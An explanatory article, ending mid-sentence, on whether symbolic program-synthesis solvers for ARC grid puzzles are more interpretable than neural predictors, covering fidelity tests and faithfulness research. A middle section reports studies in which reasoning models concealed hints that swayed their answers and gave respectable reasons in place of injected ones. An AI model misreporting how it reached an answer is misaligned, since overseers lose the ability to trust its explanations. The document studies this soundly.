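# Are symbolic program-synthesis solvers more interpretable than neural grid predictors?

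## Grid puzzles and the two ways of solving them

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The solver, human or machine, sees a few solved examples, works out what the rule might be and produces the answer for a new grid. AI researchers have taken two main approaches. Some build systems that search for an explicit program and run it, while others train a neural network to output the answer grid directly. Researchers who build program-searching systems often say that these are more interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can see how the system reached its answer. For example, Case and Danger call the reasoning of their program-searching solver "100% human-readable" in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

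### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as a test of how efficiently a person or machine picks up a new skill. Each puzzle has two to six demonstrations, each pairing an input grid with its correct output grid, followed by a test input (occasionally two or three) with the output missing. A grid is a rectangle of cells, from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and each cell holds one of ten values. People see these values as colours, but for a program the puzzle is a mapping from one two-dimensional array of numbers to another, as Knoop and Chollet point out in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024).

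The test-taker chooses the height and width of the output grid and fills in every cell, and a single wrong cell means failure. A 30-by-30 grid has 900 cells and can be filled in 10^900 ways, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input, partly to cover puzzles that "may be slightly ambiguous"; the later contests allow two. The score depends only on the grid, so a solver never has to state which rule it used.

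Every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can learn the rules in advance. But the puzzles all draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, basic concepts that people everywhere have and typically acquire before the age of four. One is the idea of an object, which holds together, persists when something covers part of it, and can bump into other things. Others are counting and comparing small quantities, and simple geometry (lines, symmetry, inside and outside). Chollet also lists goal-directed action, but concedes that the puzzles may not strictly need it. In one of his examples, a red shape slides across the grid until it touches a blue one. In another, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. In a third, the answer is the shape that appears most often.

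ARC-AGI-1, the original version, has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which the organisers keep hidden for testing. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that it keeps the format but has harder puzzles, each of which at least two ordinary people solved. Many of the puzzles combine two or more rules. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 contest solved 91.25% of the private set. ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contests, describes it as a set of "video-game-like environments", which an agent has to explore to discover the goal. Because ARC-AGI-3 has no solved grid pairs for a program to fit, the comparison between the two kinds of solver covers only the first two versions and puzzles in the same format.

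### Two kinds of solver

Write the demonstrations as pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ and the test input as $x^*$. A symbolic solver works in some programming language $L$, made up of discrete, named operations. It looks for a program $p$ in $L$ such that

$$p(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, n$$

and then returns $p(x^*)$. Computer scientists call this kind of search program synthesis, and ARC researchers often call the whole approach induction.

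A computer can check the condition exactly by running $p$ on each demonstration input and comparing the result with the given output. But usually, more than one program meets the condition. In a general-purpose language such as Python, a program can meet it by storing the demonstration outputs and looking them up, but that program is useless on $x^*$. A symbolic solver therefore also needs a way to choose among the programs that fit, often a preference for short ones. Chollet sketched such a solver in 2019 but doubted that picking the simplest fitting program would generalise well to the test inputs.

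A direct grid predictor has no $p$. It is a neural network with weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts), which assigns probabilities to possible output grids. Ideally it returns the most probable one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; P_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x^*)$$

The usual name for this is transduction. No network can compare 10^900 grids one at a time, so real systems approximate the maximum, using quite different methods.

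Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural predictor. Each input and output pair becomes one sequence of tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trains from scratch on these sequences by learning to predict the next token. Each puzzle also gets its own learned vector, a list of numbers that identifies the puzzle to the network. The demonstrations influence the answer through this training, which adjusts the network's weights and the puzzle's vector. The Tiny Recursive Model instead starts from a provisional answer and revises it for up to 16 rounds, updating an internal state along the way. Neither system writes down a rule at any point.

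Knoop and Chollet compare the two approaches. In machine learning, the model is a function with adjustable numerical parameters, and gradient descent finds good values for them through many small corrections that each reduce the error. In program synthesis, the model is a graph of operations, which the system finds by trying combinations. Machine learning tends to run short of data. Program synthesis can work from a few examples, but the number of candidate programs grows rapidly as programs get longer.

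Under the definition above, the program $p$ has to be an expression in $L$ that the system writes out and then executes. Chollet and colleagues use "program" more broadly when they describe training on a single puzzle as a way of making a network's weights encode a program that solves it. Their usage is reasonable, since the weights determine an output for every input, but it would make every direct grid predictor a program synthesiser and remove the distinction between the two kinds of solver.

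### What the programs are made of

For $L$, many symbolic solvers use a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of problem. An ARC DSL might include "recolour", "rotate" or "largest object". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) found that the program that won the first ARC contest in 2020 built its solutions by chaining operations from a hand-made set of 142 grid operations. Even if no operation had any settings to choose, there would be about 400 million different chains of four. Other solvers skip the DSL and write ordinary Python, which can express far more but gives the search many more possible programs to consider.

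An operation like "largest object" requires the system to have already found the objects. An object list describes a grid as a set of objects with properties such as colour, size and position. One entry might be "blue, 4 cells, top left corner at row 2, column 5". A knowledge graph also records relations. Its nodes stand for cells, objects or whole grids, and labelled links such as "left of", "touches" or "same shape as" join them.

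Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, built a solver that shows how these pieces fit together. A parser turns the input grid into a graph, a program changes the graph, and a projector draws the output grid from the result. So their $p$ is really three functions applied in turn:

$$p(x) = \text{project}(\text{transform}(\text{parse}(x)))$$

The parser has its own settings. One groups cells into an object only if they share an edge, while another also groups cells that touch at a corner, so it treats two green shapes that meet at a corner as one object instead of two. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, adjusts the parser and the projector along with the program, so what counts as an object can change from one puzzle to the next.

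### Systems that mix the two

Case and Danger place symbolic and neural AI at two ends of a spectrum, and many ARC systems fall somewhere in the middle, partly because the two approaches tend to solve different puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reported that all of that year's top scores came from combining them. A later survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), likewise found that the best results came from combining learned representations, explicit composition and search.

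Solvers mix the two methods at different points, and where they do so affects how interpretable they are. Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 entry had the language model GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle and ran each one on the demonstrations. This is a symbolic solver by the definition above because a program produces the answer, even though a large neural network proposed the program. Case and Danger's solver uses no neural network, but for the contest they paired it with a neural solver, and the pair scored higher than either alone. To interpret an answer from the pair, a reader would first have to find out which solver supplied the grid.

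*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that is harder to classify. Agents running on a language model write and test programs, and then a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the candidate output grids. The submitted grid may therefore not be the output of any program the system wrote, even if those programs are readable.

### A running example

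Take a puzzle with three demonstrations. Each input grid shows three blue objects on a black background, one on the left, one in the middle and one on the right. In each output grid, one object has turned red and nothing else has changed. The puzzle's author intended the rule "the smallest object turns red". The sizes are as follows.

| Grid | Left object | Middle object | Right object |
|---|---|---|---|
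| Demonstration 1 | 2 cells | 4 cells | 6 cells |
| Demonstration 2 | 1 cell | 6 cells | 3 cells |
| Demonstration 3 | 3 cells | 5 cells | 4 cells |
| Test input | 2 cells | 6 cells | 4 cells |

In all four rows the smallest object is also the leftmost one. (The author did not intend this. With three demonstrations, such accidents are easy to miss.) So there are at least two rules that fit. The first, as a program:

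```
target = min(objects(grid), key=size)
return recolour(grid, target, RED)
```

And the second:

```
target = min(objects(grid), key=left_edge)
return recolour(grid, target, RED)
```

Here `objects` turns the grid into a list of objects, `min` picks the one with the lowest value of the property given by `key`, and `recolour` paints it red. Both programs reproduce all three demonstrations and give the right answer on the test input, so a symbolic solver could return either and get full marks. They are also equally long, so a preference for shorter programs will not separate them unless the language makes one property shorter to write than the other. Their outputs differ only on grids where the smallest object is not the leftmost, and this puzzle contains no such grid.

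A direct grid predictor that solves the puzzle returns the same grid, with the left object in red. We can't tell from that grid whether the network responded to size, position, some blend of the two, or something with no short name in English. Moskvichev and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a counting puzzle, where a correct answer does not establish that the solver can count, because it may have used another strategy that happened to work. To address this, they created ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the ARC format that covers 16 concepts, with ten puzzles per concept and three test inputs per puzzle. A solver that relies on an accidental feature of one puzzle should fail on the variations.

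The two lines of code for the red-object puzzle state a rule, which the predictor does not provide, but they only partly explain the solver's answer. They call `objects`, which is defined elsewhere, so a reader can't tell from these lines how it divides the grid. They also don't show why the search returned `size` when `left_edge` fitted just as well. Interpretability also depends on the reader. A programmer can understand `min(objects(grid), key=size)` at a glance, but someone who has never programmed might understand a sentence or a picture more easily.

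Interpretability can also be tested in different ways. Researchers could check whether the code really produced the submitted grid, give people the rule and a new grid and see whether they can work out the output, or ask people whether the explanation satisfies them. A solver might do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Which kind of solver is more interpretable therefore depends on who is trying to understand it, which part of the solving they want to understand, and how interpretability is measured.

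## What counts as a faithful explanation of a solution

Both camps in the argument over ARC solvers want faithful explanations, meaning ones that match what actually produced the answer. Case and Danger's phrase "100% human-readable" refers to whether a person can follow the text, and a text that is easy to follow can still be wrong about where the answer came from.

### Readable, simulatable, plausible, faithful

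Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation". The two-line program for the red-object puzzle meets this standard, at least for a reader who knows how `objects` works. A chain of forty grid operations might not, even if each line makes sense on its own. Lipton therefore denies that rule-based systems are inherently interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. It also matters whether the reader wants to check one answer or understand the whole model. A person might easily check one answer from a decision tree with thousands of branches, because each input follows a single short path, but never understand the whole tree. Much the same would be true of a long ARC program full of special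 cases.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a language model outputs the grid for the red-object puzzle and adds the sentence "the smallest object turns red". The sentence is readable, anyone can apply it by hand, and it sounds right, but the network may have arrived at the grid in a different way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a system's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the system reached it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge will rely on it.

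Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by rating explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

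Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants researchers to build models that people can understand directly, because such models provide their own explanations, "which are faithful to what the model actually computes". Rudin argues that a second model built to explain a black box can't match it everywhere, since if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. But Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify. They cite attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each word of its input, which some researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that.

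For symbolic ARC solvers, the two positions are more similar than they seem. Anyone can run a program, so part of the claim is easy to verify, but a solver does more than run the program.

### Four things an explanation can match

An explanation of a solution can cover the **computation** that turned the test input into the submitted grid. If a program did this, the program is a faithful explanation of that step by construction. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a question-answering system built on this principle, in which a language model translates the question into a chain of symbolic steps and a deterministic solver executes them to get the answer. The guarantee also covers wrong answers, because a program that paints the wrong object red still shows exactly how the wrong grid was produced. The guarantee no longer holds if anything alters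 the grid after the program has run, as the refiner can in the agent system that Frieder describes.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system for logic problems, promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". In an ARC solver, much of the formulation happens when the parser divides the grid into objects, so the same two lines of code can produce different grids depending on the parser's setting. Suppose a grid has two blue cells that touch only at a corner, plus solid blue blocks of 4 and 6 cells. If the parser joins cells that touch at corners, the pair is one object of 2 cells, and "recolour the smallest" turns both cells red. If it joins cells only along edges, the pair is two objects of 1 cell each, and only one turns red because `min` returns whichever comes first in the list.

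**The choice of rule.** A program does not show why the solver chose it over others that fit, for example why it used `size` rather than `left_edge`. Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers*, call program synthesisers "algorithmic black boxes" for a related reason. The finished program is guaranteed to meet its specification, but the synthesiser does not explain how. If a solver tries programs in a fixed order and stops at the first that fits, "it came first in the order" is a completely faithful explanation, though few people would find it satisfying. If a language model proposed the program, the reason is somewhere in the network. A project page for *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists the interpretability of the translation stage, where the language model writes the symbolic steps, as the remaining challenge.

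People often want an explanation so that they can predict what a system will do on new inputs. If a solver keeps its program and applies it to another test grid from the same puzzle, the program predicts the result exactly. If the solver searches again each time, and the search involves random sampling, it might return `size` on one run and `left_edge` on the next. If someone changes the demonstrations, the old program is little help in predicting which program the solver will find. Executing a program therefore guarantees only faithfulness to the computation. The other three kinds of faithfulness, including faithfulness to behaviour on new inputs, depend on how the particular solver works.

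### Testing an explanation

We can treat the solver $f$ and the explanation $e$ as functions that take a grid and return a grid. If the explanation is a sentence, people can compute $e$ by applying the sentence to each grid.

The easiest test is to compute $e(x^*)$ and compare it with the solver's submitted grid. If they differ, the stated rule did not produce the answer. A match is only weak evidence that it did, because whoever wrote the explanation probably chose it to match. Running $e$ on the demonstrations adds a few more comparisons with the same weakness.

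A better test uses fresh inputs that played no part in choosing the explanation. Fidelity is the share of inputs $x$ in a test set $X$ on which the explanation and the solver agree:

$$\text{fidelity}(e, f) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[e(x) = f(x)]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives the same formula for models that sort inputs into categories.

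Suppose a solver always recolours the leftmost object, but someone explains it as recolouring the smallest. The explanation fits all four of the puzzle's original grids. It can then be tested on ten new ones.

| Fresh grid | Sizes (left, middle, right) | Solver recolours | Explanation gives | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 3 | left | left | yes |
| 2 | 4, 1, 6 | left | middle | no |
| 3 | 5, 3, 2 | left | right | no |
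| 4 | 1, 4, 2 | left | left | yes |
| 5 | 6, 2, 4 | left | middle | no |
| 6 | 3, 6, 5 | left | left | yes |
| 7 | 4, 5, 1 | left | right | no |
| 8 | 2, 3, 7 | left | left | yes |
| 9 | 5, 4, 6 | left | middle | no |
| 10 | 7, 3, 1 | left | right | no |

Fidelity is 4/10, or 0.4. Even that flatters the explanation. If three objects of different sizes sit in random order, the smallest will be leftmost one time in three, so a score of 0.4 is about what coincidence would produce. (Ten grids is also a small sample. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 12% and 74%, although a single mismatch is enough to show that the two rules differ.)

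The score depends heavily on $X$. Fidelity will be 1 if the fresh grids come from a generator that always puts the smallest object on the left, and 0 if a tester picks only grids on which the two rules give different outputs. Scoring cell by cell would also be misleading. On grid 2, the solver paints four cells and the explanation paints one different cell, so on a 10-by-10 grid their outputs match on 95 of 100 cells even though they change different objects.

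Even perfect fidelity wouldn't show that an explanation describes how the solver reached its answer. One program could sort the three objects from smallest to largest and keep the first, while another could delete the largest, then delete the larger of the remaining two. If no two objects are the same size, the programs always return the same grid, but they calculate it differently. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that fidelity tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way, an assumption that is false here. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) separates external fidelity (agreement between outputs) from internal fidelity (agreement between decision processes).

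Rudin gives the real example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS, found that the simpler model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only the other two. ProPublica's model could therefore match the scores fairly well even if COMPAS did not use race.

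Fidelity to a solver is also different from being right about the puzzle. "The smallest object turns red" is the intended rule, but it is a false account of the leftmost-object solver. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that, conversely, written reasoning can reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that simple models fitted to a neural network's predictions could track the network closely while missing the patterns that made it more accurate than simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the data worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data.

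A researcher can investigate the process by changing an intermediate step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. In the running example, the solver turns the test input into a list of objects with sizes 2, 6 and 4. The researcher can change the middle object's size from 6 to 1, leave its position alone, and run the rest of the program. A solver that uses size will now paint the middle object red, while one that uses position will still paint the left one, so this edit distinguishes two rules that none of the original four grids could.

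*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that write out an intermediate step before answering. Under one definition, the reasoning is faithful if the step and the answer are both correct. But a model could reach the answer another way and still write a correct step, and checking for correctness wouldn't reveal that. The stronger definition requires that when a researcher replaces the step with one that doesn't follow from the prompt, the answer follows from the replacement.

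Researchers don't routinely run such tests. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies that use rules, programs or other symbols to explain or constrain neural networks. They found that evaluation methods varied widely, and they recommend reporting faithfulness alongside accuracy.

### Explanations that language models write

Many neural ARC solvers are language models that reason in words before giving a grid, and the words often include a rule. Nothing executes that rule, so it isn't guaranteed to be faithful even to the model's own computation. The usual training doesn't guarantee this either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, rewarded correct answers in the right format without checking the content of the reasoning. Such training favours text that helps the model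 reach correct answers, whether or not the text is a valid derivation. Experiments on whether such text is faithful have mostly used material such as exam questions and maths problems, so they apply to grids only by analogy.

A common test of faithfulness is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Young ran each question without a hint, then added one of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their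 reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

These percentages depend partly on how the cases are judged. A different automatic procedure for judging the same 10,276 cases gave an overall figure of 82.6%, and for hints that appealed to an expert, the two procedures gave 53.9% and 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and looser judging. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies. The rule an ARC solver gives in its final reply may therefore leave out something in its longer reasoning.

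Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that a model's written reasoning does affect its answer. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, choosing 50 requests for which one item almost always appeared. Einstein was in over 99% of the lists of scientists. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave Einstein out. Some reasons were outlandish (hatred of humans) and some were mild (pseudoscientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name). With the outlandish reasons, the expected item appeared in only 26.4% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8% of those from the two Qwen models.

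Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. The models seldom gave the inserted reason when it was outlandish (1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of the time, depending on the model), and gave it 14.2% to 70.9% of the time when it was mild. The judging was strict, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Typically, the model gave a more respectable reason instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. This is a good reason to distrust a rule that a researcher gets by asking a model to explain its answer to an ARC task afterwards, even if the model's earlier reasoning did help produce that answer.

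A model may also continue a long chain of reasoning after its answer is effectively fixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of two large models at many points. They tried to predict the final answer with a probe (a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity), by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by giving the text so far to another language model. On MMLU-Redux, a set of fairly easy exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the answer was evident from the text. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of the three methods rose more nearly together. Boppana and colleagues measured how far the probe's rate of improvement differed from that of the model reading the text, where 0 means that they improve in step. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy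 set and 0.012 on the hard one. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the two sets was less clear.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, but this is less of a concern because the forced answers showed much the same pattern. If ARC puzzles are like the harder questions, reasoning about them should be more informative than reasoning about easy ones, but we can't tell that from exam results.

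Even when reasoning matters overall, a reader may not be able to tell which parts matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a solution to a maths problem. They had the model continue from just before the step and from just after it, 50 times each, and compared how often it reached its original final answer:

$$A = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text including the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before the step})$$

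In one geometry solution, a sentence about whether the coordinates of point A were wrong raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. A very similar earlier sentence, about the problem setup, did not change it. For one small model, only 1.8% of steps shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Language models did poorly at finding those steps from the text. On correct solutions, even specially trained models reached only 10–20% of the highest score possible given the measurement noise. However, the measure gives a score of zero to any calculation that the model would reliably redo if it were deleted, even though the answer depends on it.

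The results are kinder to written explanations when the aim is only to predict behaviour on new inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of people and situations and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. A second model then guessed how the first would judge a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. They report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

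$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, it adds 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, a gain of 25%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanation carried some information specific to that model.

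But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five guessing models to the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 answered that a car should continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it answered that the car should swerve. The stated principle fits the first answer but not the second, just as "the smallest object" fits the original red-object puzzle but fails on new grids.

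Researchers also call this kind of test simulatability, although Lipton uses the term for a person working through the model itself. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes it as a special case of faithfulness in which a human or a language model makes the predictions. The test covers behaviour on new inputs and provides little information about the computation.

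Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, accept that limit and treat an explanation as a claim about what would happen if someone edited the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. That is good evidence that the names caused the error, and it required no knowledge of the network's internals. The researchers also gave three tools for reading a model's internal activity to an agent that predicted the effects of such edits, but it did no better with any of them than an agent that saw only the conversation. One of the tools describes the internal activity in ordinary sentences. Its descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour that changed,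 but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

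## The case that a symbolic solution explains itself

Researchers who build symbolic solvers argue that the program that produces a grid also explains it. A reader can check the program line by line, without needing a separate explanation after the fact.

Chaudhuri gives a general version of the argument in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a 2025 handbook chapter. To interpret a model written as a program, a person reads the code one step at a time and works out what each basic operation means. Some other models, such as short decision trees, are also easy to read but do poorly on complex tasks. A program can be short and still do something complicated if its language has suitable operations. In an ARC program, the word `objects` might stand for fifty lines of code that go through the grid and group neighbouring cells. A reader who already knows what `objects` does can skip that code.

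Chaudhuri gives an example from biology, in which a system called NEAR learned a short program that marks when two laboratory mice are sniffing in a video. The program's accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network. In English, its rule is that the mice are sniffing if they are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations are similar. This translation omits nine fitted numbers in the code. A biologist who has seen mice sit side by side without sniffing can point to the part of the rule that is wrong.

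Other software can also check a program. Chaudhuri notes that methods for proving things about software work efficiently on programs that are small or that divide into parts, and that neural networks are neither small nor divisible in this way. In the two-line program for the red-object puzzle, for example, the `recolour` operation changes only colours, so the output grid must have the same height and width as the input. This holds for every possible input grid, whereas a fidelity score covers only the grids that somebody has tried.

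Readable steps are especially useful when an answer is wrong. Suppose a solver has produced the program "recolour the smallest object", and someone runs it on a new 10-by-10 grid with three blue objects. Two are solid blocks of 4 and 6 cells, and the third is a ring of 8 cells around a single black cell. The block of 4 should turn red, but the program paints the black cell inside the ring instead. To find out why, a reader can print the program's intermediate list of objects.

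| Object | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Background | black | 81 |
| Ring | blue | 8 |
| Large block | blue | 6 |
| Small block | blue | 4 |
| Inside of the ring | black | 1 |

The program correctly picked the smallest object in its list, but `objects` had mistakenly counted black regions as objects. This made no difference in the demonstrations because their only black region was the background, which was never the smallest. The reader can change only `objects`, so that it skips black cells, and rerun the demonstrations to check that the program still fits them. A direct grid predictor that made the same mistake would have no such line to edit. Its developers could train it on more examples, but they would have to test it again to learn what else had changed.

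### A graph of everything in the grid

All this assumes that the program deals in things people recognise, like objects and sizes. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Abductive Symbolic Solver on Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, designed a solver with this in mind, and wanted its solutions to cover why a grid changed as well as what changed. In one of their puzzles, four orange cells appear around a blue cell. After one demonstration, a person can't tell whether the blue cell's colour or its position matters more, but after three it is clear that the colour matters. They call this abductive reasoning, or inferring the best explanation from incomplete observations. They also argue that for reasoning tasks, "it is necessary to check both the solution and the answer", which a person can only do if the solver provides a solution.

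Their solver first turns each pair of grids into a knowledge graph with four layers. The table shows how many nodes each layer would have for the first demonstration of the red-object puzzle, if the grids are 10 by 10 and the background doesn't count as an object.

| Layer | What a node stands for | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | One cell of either grid | 200 |
| Objects | A group of cells that forms an object | 6 |
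| Grids | The whole input or output grid | 2 |
| Pairs | The input and output together | 1 |

The solver then links the nodes, using 22 operations that each compute or compare a property. Most apply to every layer, such as those for height, width, dominant colour and symmetry. A few apply only to cells, such as the distance between two of them. An operation can draw a link because two nodes share a property, one node has a particular property, or one node contains another. In the red-object puzzle, links would record facts that a person describing the puzzle might well mention: that the left object in the input contains two particular cells, that it has the same colour as the middle and right objects, and that an object in the same position in the output has a different colour.

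However, the graph also records many facts that nobody would mention. Lim and colleagues report that a graph can have millions of links. A pair of 30-by-30 grids has 1,800 cells, which form about 1.6 million pairs, and a single operation such as "same colour" could link a large share of them. The graph they print as an illustration is heavily simplified. A reader could look up and understand any one link in the full graph, but could not read all of it.

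### A rule in two parts

A component called the Synthesizer searches for sequences of operations that lead from some node of the input to the desired output. It tries every combination up to a fixed length, which was two operations in the experiments. When a sequence works, a component called the Specifier looks for the smallest set of properties that picks out the starting node and no other, such as being the largest object or having a certain colour. Lim and colleagues call the sequence a path and the properties constraints, and they write the solver's rule as

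$$\text{path}(\text{constraints}(KG)) \Rightarrow \text{prediction}$$

where $KG$ is the knowledge graph. In words, the rule uses the constraints to find a node and then applies the path to it. After the first demonstration there may be many such rules. The solver tries them on the remaining demonstrations and keeps those that give the right result every time.

Lim and colleagues had the solver predict only the output's height, width and set of colours, not which cell gets which colour. The operations in its paths are therefore mostly simple calculations, such as taking a node's height or width, counting the objects inside it, combining sets of colours, and turning a number $x$ into $ax + b$.

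To see how this works, take the height of the output in the red-object puzzle, again with 10-by-10 grids. In the first demonstration, the Synthesizer can reach 10 by starting from the whole input grid and taking its height. But suppose the left object is two cells tall. Then the Synthesizer can also reach 10 by taking the left object's height and multiplying by 5, if it happens to try that number. Both paths are short enough, so both survive for now. In the second demonstration, the left object is a single cell, and multiplying its height by 5 gives 5. The solver drops that rule and keeps the other, which a reader would see as roughly "take the whole input grid and return its height". (Taking the width survives as well, because the grids are square.)

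The colours are harder, because the output contains black, blue and red but the input has no red. The colour operations that Lim and colleagues describe pass on or combine existing colours, so the solver would probably get the colours wrong. Their worked example recolours the largest rectangle to match a single cell inside it, so the new colour is already in the input.

A version of the solver that drew the whole grid would need an operation like `recolour`, and the Specifier would have to pick out the left object. It could not use colour, since all three objects are blue, or exact size, since the object that changes has 2 cells in one demonstration, 1 in the next and 3 in the last. "Smallest" would work if the graph records it, and so would "leftmost". Each is a single constraint, so preferring the fewest constraints would not determine which to use.

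Lim and colleagues ran the solver on 400 ARC puzzles, once with ten operations available to the Synthesizer and once with five.

| What the solver had to get right | Ten operations | Five operations |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 91.5% | 52.25% |
| Width | 91.25% | 50.75% |
| Height and width | 90.5% | 49.25% |
| Set of colours | 74.75% | 44% |
| All three | 66.5% | 21% |

These figures are not comparable with ordinary ARC scores, because a solver can get the output's size and colours right without being able to solve the puzzle. In many puzzles, including the red-object one, the output is the same size as the input. Lim and colleagues don't compare their solver with one that always copies the input's size, which would have been a useful baseline.

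They do compare it with a version that has no knowledge graph. The version with the graph did better on every measure, especially on colours, and they take this as evidence that the graph captures useful knowledge. But the Specifier works by searching the graph, so removing the graph also removes the Specifier. The gain could come from the richer description of the grid, the method of choosing nodes, or both.

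For each prediction, a reader gets a description of one node and a sequence of at most two operations. This rule is simple enough that most people could apply it by hand once they knew what the operations did. Lim and colleagues call their solutions interpretable, but they did not measure this, for example by asking people to predict results from the rules. It is also unclear how readable the rules would remain if the solver had to fill in the cells, which would presumably take longer paths and more operations.

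### Selecting objects and changing them

*Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Khalil and Sanner, 2022) had already introduced ARGA (Abstract Reasoning with Graph Abstractions), a graph-based solver that does draw the whole output grid. Its graphs are much smaller than those of Lim and colleagues because each node is an object, and the individual cells are part of the node's description. One of its graphs links two objects if they have cells in the same row or column.

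An ARGA program is a list of steps, each of which selects some objects and changes them. In one puzzle, every object in the input is grey. The objects with exactly six cells should turn red and the others blue. Put into words, ARGA's program is

```
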